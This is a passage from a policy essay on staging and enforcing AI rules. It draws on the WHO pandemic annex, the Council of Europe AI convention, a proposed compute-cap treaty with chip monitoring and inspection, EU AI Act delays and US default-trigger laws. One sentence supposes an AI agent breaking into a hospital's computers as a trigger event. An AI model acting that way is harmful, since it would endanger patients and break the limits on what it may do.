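The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after three years of negotiation. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it, and 11 abstained (Greenup and Morich 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted*). The United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO and did not take part in the final rounds. Negotiators settled the last dispute, over whether companies could be forced to share manufacturing knowledge, by adding a footnote that defined the words "as mutually agreed".

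Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement postponed the details of its central exchange, in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a fair share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. The main text contains the principles and a target that, in a pandemic, each participating manufacturer should make 20 percent of its production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. An annex was to specify who must sign what, and when. The agreement opens for signature only after WHO's members adopt that annex, and it would enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, according to WHO.

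The annex was due in May 2026. In late March the working group scheduled an extra session for April, but on May 1 its members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). On May 22 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, extended the talks by a year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models under discussion in July. The African countries want countries that provide pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding duties early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several forms of access. Both models include binding contracts, but governments disagree about how much the annex should specify. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations from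 the first stage of research would slow science and drive companies out of the system.

Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that delegates at the September session were also still negotiating some basic definitions, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". That month, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that when the next session opened on November 2, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that worked and could improve. The session ended without an annex. The target is now the assembly of May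 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

More than eighteen months after its adoption, the agreement binds nobody. Even if the annex is ready in May 2027, Greenup and Morich expect that ratification could take years. If the annex is completed, it will come at least seven years after the start of the pandemic that prompted it.

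The design has the same flaw as the American cyber reporting law, whose duties start only when the agency finishes its rule, though governments had a better reason for it here. Algeria, speaking for the African group and several other countries, told the November session that access and benefit-sharing are "two inseparable pillars". If the agreement could enter into force without the annex, the countries that hold the samples would probably lose much of their leverage over the countries that make the vaccines. Governments could have delayed only the pathogen-sharing duties and let the duties on prevention and supply chains start. They could also have agreed on an interim contract, perhaps modelled on the standard contracts WHO has had for sharing influenza samples since 2011.

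The ozone and pandemic negotiators postponed different things. In Montreal, governments agreed to cut CFCs and on a procedure for further cuts, and left later meetings to change the figures. WHO's members agreed that an exchange should be fair but had not settled its terms. An annex suits figures that need updating, but moving an unresolved dispute there only postpones it until people are less frightened.

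### A general AI convention and a detailed draft

Existing AI treaty texts range from very general to very demanding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. Countries that join the convention must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* lists provisions for risk and impact assessments, harm reduction and possible bans or moratoria on some systems. The convention sets no compute threshold, provides for no inspectors and exempts national defence.

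The convention is also flexible about private companies, which build nearly all the most advanced models. A member can apply the convention's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the duties, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

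The convention's flexibility has not brought it into force quickly. By October 23, 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. At least four countries still have to ratify it, including three members, since the EU is not a member. In 1986 three states were enough, and they acted within a day. The difference probably has more to do with fear than with wording, since no disaster has made ratifying the AI convention urgent.

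In an early draft that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, the negotiators noted that the convention's "framework character" allowed for further instruments on specific sectors, so later protocols could supply the missing detail. But the final text has nothing like the ozone adjustment rule, and every party must accept an amendment. A protocol on advanced AI would therefore have to go through ratification from the beginning, and China would be outside it.

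Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, have written a much more demanding text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary, and has the fixed architecture that Chatham House wants in an off-the-shelf agreement. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing some principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

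The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence.

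Those numbers are consistent with each other. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half its maximum speed at low precision, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could in principle pass the banned level in under three hours.

Scher and colleagues expect that governments may change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the banned level would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to keep covering equally capable models. Their proposed research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but are among the hardest parts to agree on, so a first agreement might well lack them.

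The amendment procedure then becomes very important. During the 26 months that the Kigali Amendment took to enter into force, a training run of fixed size would have become about eleven times as effective. During the eight months of the London adjustment, it would have become about twice as effective. An adjustment clause for an AI treaty might run (with an invented deadline):

> No party may allow an AI training run above the limit in Annex A. The parties may change that limit by a two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China. The new limit binds every party 90 days after the vote.

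The clause gives each of the two main powers a veto, much as the first ozone rule protected the largest users of CFCs. Neither would be likely to sign without one. The same majority can raise the limit, which matters if delegates set it too low out of fear. Requiring consensus to raise it, as advocates of a strict treaty may prefer, could let any single country keep a mistaken limit in place indefinitely.

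### What governments could sign within weeks

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A crisis might let governments start at a later stage, but some parts of the agreement are much closer to ready than others.

| Part of an AI agreement | What governments could sign within weeks | What would have to wait |
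|---|---|---|
| General duties on rights and risk (Council of Europe) | The existing convention | Ratification and national laws |
| Notice of AI incidents that cross borders (modelled on 1986) | A duty, a deadline in hours and a contact point in each country | A full list of incidents |
| Limit on training (Scher and colleagues) | The ban and its first figure | Proof that data centres obey it |
| Register of AI chips (Scher and colleagues) | A duty to declare the largest sites | A search for undeclared chips |
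| Inspection (Scher and colleagues) | A right of access to named sites | Trained inspectors, equipment and rules on trade secrets |
| Limits on research (Scher and colleagues) | Very little | A workable definition, and a way to check thousands of researchers |

Signing the Council of Europe convention in a crisis would be easy but would change little, because it requires no country to stop or disclose a dangerous training run. The notification duty is the best candidate for a quick agreement. Two governments could start it, and others could join later. In the United States, the president could probably sign it as an executive agreement, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The agreement could also allow states to apply it provisionally while they ratify it, as the 1986 conventions do.

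A training ban could be written in one sentence, but each side would want proof that the other was obeying it. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A model's weights are the numbers that its developer sets through training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by monitoring chips, which inspectors can count without seeing the weights. But their agreement lets data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish that work from training. They also have to check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, which raises much of China's objection again.

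Existing tools can only be a temporary solution. Intelligence agencies can find large data centres from their power consumption and supply chains, but a busy data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need continuous physical access until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips.

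A complete shutdown of the largest sites for, say, 30 days would be much easier to check, because a switched-off data centre draws little power. It would also cut off services that businesses and hospitals use every day, so governments would probably accept it only in an extreme emergency. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is harder to verify because it is meant to preserve useful work.

Nuclear testing shows what can happen when governments sign only what they can already verify. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. Its five articles banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections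 to allow. Both countries then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, nearly all of them underground. States adopted a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and it still isn't in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have refused.

The 1963 treaty was still worth having because it removed most of the radioactive fallout. But the fallout had also alarmed the public, and without it there was less pressure to deal with the rest. An AI agreement limited to incident reports could have the same effect if governments treated it as the solution. The best time to ask for inspections is therefore while leaders are still frightened. The first text could name a few of the largest data centres on each side and give inspectors the right to enter them from a fixed date. An annex could then settle which instruments the inspectors may bring and how they must protect trade secrets.

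## Phasing obligations in over time

A treaty can stage an obligation, for example by letting inspectors into data centres only from a fixed later date. National laws stage obligations much more often, usually because companies would fight a duty that began at once and the regulator has no staff to enforce it yet. Staging lets legislators vote for the duty while a disaster is still in the news, without making companies pay for it until later.

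The delay also gives opponents years to try to get the law changed before the obligations start. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises sharply and then fades as people realise what solving it would cost. The affected companies stay interested after the public's attention has faded.

### Four ways to stage a duty

| Staged by | Example | What it buys | How it can fail |
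|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The EU AI Act's bans began six months after it took effect, most other duties after two years | Everyone can plan | All the companies face one deadline and campaign against it together |
| Company size | US audits of internal financial controls, with large companies first | Fewer opponents, and a small first group to supervise | The last group never joins |
| Type of system | EU rules for AI in hiring, then for AI in lifts | The regulator can start where the rules are ready | Companies dispute which type they make |
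| Condition | The US cyber reporting duty, which waits for a final rule | Nobody has to comply without instructions | Whoever controls the condition controls the start |

When a law gives smaller companies more time to comply, the delay can turn into an exemption. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress required outside auditors to check listed companies' internal financial controls. Large companies complied from late 2004, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest ones, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exempted them permanently. The exemption may have been sensible, since the audits cost small companies a lot relative to their income. But a drafter who gives small firms a later date should expect them to ask for an exemption before it arrives. In AI, a company's size is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do, because a small firm can run a powerful model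 that somebody else trained.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, but its duties start on different dates for different types of system. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, or as safety components in products that the EU already regulates. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move several of the start dates.

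| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date since July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on harmful practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, December 2, 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk AI in listed areas | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
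| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The high-risk duties were delayed largely because they depended on harmonised standards. These are technical documents from European standards bodies, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many countries were also late in setting up enforcement authorities.

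The duties for general-purpose models began on time, although the Commission had not even requested standards for them. It relied instead on a code of practice, which gives companies less legal protection than a standard but was ready. The duties also applied to far fewer companies, which probably made them easier to start.

### A condition or a fixed date

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on November 19, 2025, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other help, such as guidelines. Once the Commission had confirmed that enough help existed, companies would have had six months to comply for listed areas and twelve for regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on December 2, 2027 for listed areas and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

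Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, dropped the condition and kept those two final dates. Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, shows that by mid-March 2026 the Council and Parliament's committees both favoured fixed dates. Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

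The legislators therefore gave up any chance of an earlier start, though they may not have lost much. For the duties for listed areas to start before December 2, 2027, the Commission would have had to decide before June 2, 2027, and most of the standards were still missing in October 2026. However, the Commission could have decided that its own guidelines were enough, so the start would have depended on its judgement of its own work.

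A condition with no final date would be much worse, as the American cyber reporting law has shown. Companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, so an industry that disliked a duty could postpone it by working slowly on the standards. A drafter who does use a condition should tie it to an event that outsiders can observe, such as the publication of a particular standard, and set a final date in the statute.

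### The arguments over the delay

The main argument for postponement was that, without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements meant, which a small firm can't easily afford. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament.

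Industry groups disagreed about how to set the start date. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted it linked to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year to comply after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates and proposed the two that the legislators adopted.

The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The EU's two data protection bodies accepted that the problems were real but worried about people's rights while AI changed so quickly. Pingen reports on the legal site eucrim that they suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The suggestion is useful to any drafter because a company can usually disclose that it uses AI to screen job applicants long before anyone has agreed how to test the system for bias.

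The Commission prepared no impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. That reason is hard to accept for a sixteen-month delay to some of the Act's main protections. Part of any saving from a later start comes from not paying for protections that people go without in the meantime.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that postponing the duties also extends this exemption. Under the final text, a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system on December 1, 2027 can keep selling the same model under the exemption for years, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI companies change their products often, so many exemptions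 may not last long, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns.

### Reopening a law to change a date

Changing the date also created an opportunity to change other parts of the law. The Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in AI, moved machinery to separate rules and extended some of the lighter treatment of small firms to medium-sized ones. Reopening a law can also make it stricter, as it did when legislators added the ban on nudification.

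DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) had asked legislators to handle the delay in a separate, faster proposal, warning that the approaching deadline would force them "to choose urgency over quality". The industry group's concern was reasonable. Negotiators failed to agree in April and reached a deal on May 7, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Anyone who objected to another part of the package had to weigh that objection against the risk of missing the deadline.

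The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, also criticizes the changes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. The EU had a chance to correct its rules before they applied, but on the high-risk duties it mostly postponed the dates. This is a problem for the claim that layering keeps crude rules from becoming permanent.

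### The tanker schedule of 1990

The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. After the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously, and the president signed it on August 18, 1990.

The Act required tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding could tear the outer hull without releasing oil. New ships had to comply almost immediately. Existing single-hulled tankers had to leave American waters at an age that depended on their size, measured in gross tons:

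| Size of ship | Age limit from 1995 | From 2000 | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 14,999 gross tons | 40 years | 35 years | 25 years |
| 15,000 to 29,999 gross tons | 40 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| 30,000 gross tons or more | 28 years | 23 years | 23 years |

The limits mostly fell a little each year between these dates. Ships with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, got five more years. Ordinary single-hulled tankers had to stop by January 1, 2010, whatever their age. The last exceptions, including small vessels and tankers that unloaded far offshore, ended on January 1, 2015.

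This was a generous schedule. The Exxon Valdez had entered service in December 1986, so a ship of the same age and size could have brought oil to American ports until late 2009, more than twenty years after the spill. Most owners could use their ships for much of their normal working lives before buying double-hulled replacements, which must have made the Act easier to accept.

Congress kept the main dates for 25 years, apart from a few narrow exemptions. Some owners tried to get a later date by having their ships remeasured at a lower tonnage. Congress stopped this by fixing each ship's tonnage as of July 1, 1997.

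The interim safety rules for single-hulled ships, which Congress left to the Coast Guard, went worse. The Coast Guard had twelve months to write them, but it issued the main operating rules in 1996, about five years late, and decided in 1997 that no structural changes were worth requiring.

Double hulls seem to reduce spills. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) studied American accidents between 2001 and 2008 and found that a double hull cut the average size of a spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. Worldwide, large tanker spills fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill response organisation that shipowners fund. But they had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine in the 1980s, before the double-hull rules, so better navigation and stricter liability probably explain some of the decline.

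It is less clear whether the rule was worth its cost. Brown and Savage (1996) estimated that double hulls would cost considerably more than the damage they would prevent. The answer depends heavily on how much one values wildlife and coastline, and they wrote before most of the phase-out. Still, Congress had chosen a single technical solution in the aftermath of a disaster and never seriously reconsidered it.

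### Why the tanker dates held

The tanker rule required double hulls, which shipyards already knew how to build, so it did not depend on a standard that had yet to be written. The Coast Guard still had to specify details such as the space between the hulls. The rule also applied to foreign ships in American waters, so American owners could not complain that foreign competitors escaped it.

The gradual schedule probably helped too. Only a limited number of ships reached the age limit each year, so most other owners had no urgent reason to campaign for a delay. Owners who had already paid for double hulls had a reason to oppose a delay, because it would have helped rivals with cheaper ships. The EU's high-risk duties for listed areas, by contrast, were due to start for everyone on one day, with no earlier group of companies that had already complied.

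Congress also chose its cut-off date well. A ship generally counted as existing only if its owner had ordered it by June 30, 1990, seven weeks before the Act became law, and received it before 1994. Owners therefore could not rush to order single-hulled ships after the president signed. The EU's exemption has a future cut-off date, which encourages this kind of rush. An AI law could exempt only systems that were already on sale when the sponsor introduced the bill, though legislators would need to give companies fair notice.

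The comparison has limits. Tankers last for decades, but AI models may be out of date within a year, so a fifteen-year phase-out would make little sense for AI. Making a stage hard to postpone also usually makes it hard to improve. The owners who had invested in double hulls helped to protect the tanker schedule from postponement, and they would have had the same reason to resist a cheaper alternative.

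Later disasters did change the international rules, which followed the American ones in 1992. After the tanker Erika sank off France in 1999 and the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, governments brought forward the main international phase-out of single-hull tankers, eventually to 2010. Once a schedule exists, governments can speed it up after a crisis by changing the dates, which takes far less drafting than a new law.

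### What should bind on day one

Duties that companies can carry out without a technical standard or a new agency can start at once, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and naming a responsible executive. A clearly worded ban can also start early. The EU, for example, gave companies about four months to comply with its ban on nudification. Independent safety tests usually have to wait until there are agreed tests and trained testers.

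Where possible, a duty added later should begin with new products and a few large developers and then expand in small steps. The first companies will find mistakes in the rules while those mistakes still affect few people. These companies will also have spent money on compliance, so they may object if the rest of the industry asks for an exemption.

### Making postponement require a vote

An official can postpone a duty while attracting much less attention than a legislature would. The REAL ID Act of 2005 required states to issue more secure driving licences and set a deadline of May 2008. It also let the Department of Homeland Security grant extensions, and full enforcement at airports began only in May 2025. South Korea's ministry also suspended most of its AI fines without a vote.

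A public vote doesn't guarantee that a date will hold. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. But the need for a vote did let legislators reject the Commission's condition and set firm dates. Voters can also find out who supported the delay. A clause might add that requirement without reopening everything else (the dates are invented):

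> Starting 30 days after this Act passes, a company must report serious incidents. Starting January 1, 2029, an independent auditor must test each of the company's new AI models before release. The Secretary may not postpone either duty. If the testing standards are not in force by January 1, 2028, each chamber must hold a recorded vote by July 1, 2028 on a bill that postpones the testing duty by up to six months and does nothing else.

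If either chamber rejects the bill, the duty begins on time. The vote comes six months before that date, so companies would know the outcome well in advance. Congress can't fully bind itself, since each chamber can change its own rules and a later Act can override this one. The clause would mainly make it more awkward to add a postponement to a larger bill unnoticed. The statute would also need a default trigger that specifies what auditors do if the standards never arrive.

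### Signs that a stage will slip

The earliest warning that a duty may not take effect on schedule is usually a missed deadline for something it depends on. In the EU, the standards bodies missed their first deadline more than a year before the duties for high-risk AI systems were set to begin. A drafter can make such delays visible by putting dates for the preparatory work in the statute and requiring a public progress report at each one. Other signs are unfilled enforcement posts and officials who start to promise flexibility.

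The EU's new dates could slip again. The Omnibus asks the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but sets no deadline for most of them. Guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due only on September 2, 2027, three months before the first group of duties begins on December 2. The last postponement took just over eight months from proposal to law. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the duties begin.

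## Setting what happens automatically

The auditing duty at the end of the last section starts on January 1, 2029, even if no one has written the testing standards. Without them, companies will have to hire auditors who don't know what to test. A default trigger prevents this by specifying in advance what happens if the standards aren't ready.

When a default takes effect at a deadline, people mostly argue about whether it is too harsh, because anyone can check that the deadline has passed. If the trigger is instead an event, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, they will also argue about whether the event happened.

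Either type of clause has to specify the fact that starts it, who certifies that fact, what follows and how it ends. Three American laws with deadline defaults answered these questions differently:

| | Hazardous waste, 1984 | Food labels, 1990 | Budget cuts, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has set no treatment standard by a fixed date | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued no final rules after 24 months | Congress has not enacted $1.2 trillion of savings |
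| Who certifies it | Nobody needs to | Nobody needs to, but the FDA publishes a notice | The president's budget office calculates the cuts and the president orders them |
| Consequence | Companies may not dispose of the waste on land | The FDA's proposed rules become final | Cuts to most programmes for nine years |
| How it ends | EPA sets a standard | The FDA replaces the rules | The nine years pass, or Congress changes the law |
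| Result | EPA met the strictest deadlines | The FDA was 59 days late | The cuts began in March 2013 |

### The hazardous waste law of 1984

In 1976 Congress gave EPA 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste, according to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), an article on the waste law by an EPA lawyer. EPA missed the deadline and issued the main rules between 1980 and 1982, under a court order. It then delayed further rules, and a scandal over political favouritism left Congress unwilling to trust it with another ordinary deadline.

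In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress banned companies from putting hazardous waste in landfills, ponds and other places on land, starting on fixed dates. Waste that a company had treated to EPA's standard was exempt. If EPA had set no standard, even well-treated waste would generally still have been banned from land disposal.

| Waste | Deadline | Consequence if EPA had set no standard |
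|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Full ban |
| Strong acids and certain other toxic wastes | July 1987 | Full ban |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Disposal only at sites that met the standards for new ones, and only if the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same |
| All remaining wastes | May 1990 | Full ban, including any wastes left over from the first two thirds |

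A full ban would have disrupted much of American manufacturing, and EPA would have taken the blame. Hill writes that EPA issued all of its treatment standards on time, which slightly overstates its record. EPA left some wastes in the first two groups without a standard and let the milder default apply to them until 1990. But it didn't let the full ban take effect for lack of standards, which suggests that the severity of the default mattered.

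The same law also gave EPA six months to set a treatment standard whenever it listed a new waste as hazardous after 1984, but Congress attached no default to that deadline. EPA missed it, as the agency admits in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA worked through the remaining standards in four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. Because EPA was writing the same kind of standard in both cases, the default probably explains much of the difference. However, the default may also have caused part of the delay on newly listed wastes, because staff who are racing to avoid a ban have less time for other work.

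The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) found a similar pattern more generally. Agencies miss ordinary statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them, although a deadline speeds up a rule by a few months on average. Automatic defaults appear fairly effective, but in one case study the report cites, staff neglected other duties, left decisions to junior colleagues and had too little time for some scientific questions.

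The 1984 law contained 72 deadlines, 58 of which required action within two and a half years, according to Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of the programme. He described the automatic provisions as "typically more draconian" than EPA's normal requirements. A new AI office with a small staff could not handle nearly that many deadlines, so a drafter should attach defaults only to the one or two rules the AI law most needs.

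Congress also anticipated that companies might get around the ban by keeping their waste in drums instead of burying it, so the law prohibited storage except to collect enough waste for treatment or proper disposal. An AI developer might similarly avoid a limit on releasing models by letting a subsidiary run them.

### Food labels in 1990

A ban is a workable default only if the country could tolerate stopping the activity for a while. In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, Congress instead made the FDA's own draft rules the default. The FDA had 12 months to propose rules and 24 months to finish them. If it missed the second deadline, the proposed rules would count as final.

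The FDA published most of its proposals in November 1991, nineteen days late, and received more than 40,000 comments. It missed the final deadline of November 8, 1992, amid a dispute with the Department of Agriculture over the new labels, so the proposals automatically became final that day. On January 6, 1993, the FDA revoked them and issued the rules it had developed from the comments. No company had been required to comply with the automatic rules by then, because the first duties didn't start until May.

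In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the notice that revoked the automatic rules, the FDA concluded that the default had "fully achieved its important purpose" of making everyone settle the issues quickly. The FDA was not a neutral judge, since it was explaining its own missed deadline, but Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, also found that the default pushed the agency to settle key questions. The default strengthened the FDA against the food industry and against other officials in the executive branch, because opponents could not defeat the proposals by stalling.

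Magill adds that the default received little attention while Congress considered the bill. This mildly supports the claim that layering keeps the advantage of short texts, since a default takes only a sentence or two and in this case apparently didn't cause a new dispute.

Making the agency's draft the default suits technical subjects because specialists write it, but it also gives the agency a lot of control. An official who prefers the draft to the likely compromise can wait for it to take effect, and one who opposes regulation can propose something nearly empty. If the agency never publishes a proposal, no default takes effect. To limit these problems, the statute can set minimum requirements for the proposal and include a cruder default in case the agency doesn't publish one.

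The American cyber incident reporting law could have included a default like the FDA's. CISA's very broad proposal would then have taken effect in October 2025, when the agency missed its final deadline. Companies would therefore have had a strong reason to help CISA finish a narrower rule on time, though they might also have asked Congress to suspend the default.

### The budget cuts of 2011

Congress used a default to put pressure on itself in the Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on August 2, 2011. A joint committee of senators and representatives had to find at least $1.5 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion, automatic cuts would follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015), lower interest payments would account for 18 percent of the $1.2 trillion, leaving $984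 billion to cut, or $109.3 billion a year for nine years. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes.

Congress made the cuts crude on purpose. In the first year, an agency had to cut all its affected programmes by roughly the same percentage, however useful each one was. The president's budget office, OMB, wrote in 2012 that the cuts were "never intended to be implemented".

The committee gave up on November 21, 2011. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, to March 1, 2013, and then let them happen. According to GAO's *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013), the law required the president to order them. The cuts came to about $85 billion that year and took 7.8 percent from the affected defence budgets. Agencies reduced some services and investments, according to GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014).

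EPA could avoid the waste ban by itself, but avoiding the budget cuts required agreement from both chambers and the president. Each party could hope the other would give way first, and some members preferred the cuts to the tax increases that a deal would have included. A default is therefore more likely to work on a single agency than on a divided legislature.

Congress later restored $45 billion of the cuts for 2014 and $18 billion for 2015, and raised the spending limits for every remaining year. But it also extended the automatic cuts to Medicare and some other programmes well beyond 2021, because the extra years counted as savings that could offset new spending. Congress had never wanted the default to take effect, but came to use it as a routine budgeting tool. This is a problem for the claim that layering keeps crude rules from becoming permanent, because the default can itself be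 a crude rule that stays in force.

### When a company gains from delay

A company that is deciding whether to help an agency finish a rule or to obstruct it can make a rough calculation. Suppose that the proper rule would cost the company *r* a year and the default would cost *D*, which is larger. If the agency misses its deadline, the company expects legislators or officials to suspend the default with probability *q*, which would leave it with no duty at all. The expected cost of delay is (1 − *q*)*D*, because the company pays *D* only if nobody suspends the default. Delay therefore pays when

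(1 − *q*)*D* < *r*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *r*/*D*.

If the rule costs the company $10 million a year and the default costs it $25 million, the company gains from delay when it thinks the chance of suspension is above 1 − 10/25, or 60 percent.

Making the default harsher can weaken it as a threat. If the default cost $100 million, the company would obstruct only if it were more than 90 percent sure of a suspension. But *q* is likely to rise with *D*, because an expensive default gives companies more reason to lobby and causes more lay-offs and lost services, which legislators hear about. Suppose *q* is 50 percent when the default costs $25 million. The expected cost of delay is then $12.5 million, so the company prefers the rule. If raising the cost to $100 million pushes *q* up to 95 percent, the expected cost of delay falls to $5 million, and the company prefers to obstruct.

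After the 2013 budget cuts, legislators acted faster where the harm was more visible. In April the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week both chambers had passed a bill that let the agency move money from elsewhere. Cuts to research grants and preschool places, which affected fewer people at once, stayed in force much longer.

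It may be more effective to change what applies after a suspension. Suppose officials can suspend the $25 million default only by replacing it with a simpler duty that costs $8 million. The expected cost of delay, in millions of dollars, is then 8*q* + 25(1 − *q*), and delay pays only if *q* is above about 88 percent. If the simpler duty cost as much as the rule, delay would never pay.

The 1984 waste law worked somewhat like this. EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and a company that had signed a contract to build or obtain capacity could get up to two more. Even during these delays, companies that put the waste in a landfill or pond still had to use one that met the standards for new sites.

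The calculation leaves out other companies. One company usually can't delay a rule alone, and the default may cost its competitors much more or much less. A large AI developer that already runs extensive tests might even welcome a default that its smaller rivals could barely afford.

### Defaults and lawsuits

Companies can also delay a rule by suing the agency. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that this is now the best reason for defaults. If a court strikes down a rule and nothing replaces it, a company that dislikes regulation has little to lose by suing. If a strict default would apply instead, the company may prefer to keep the rule.

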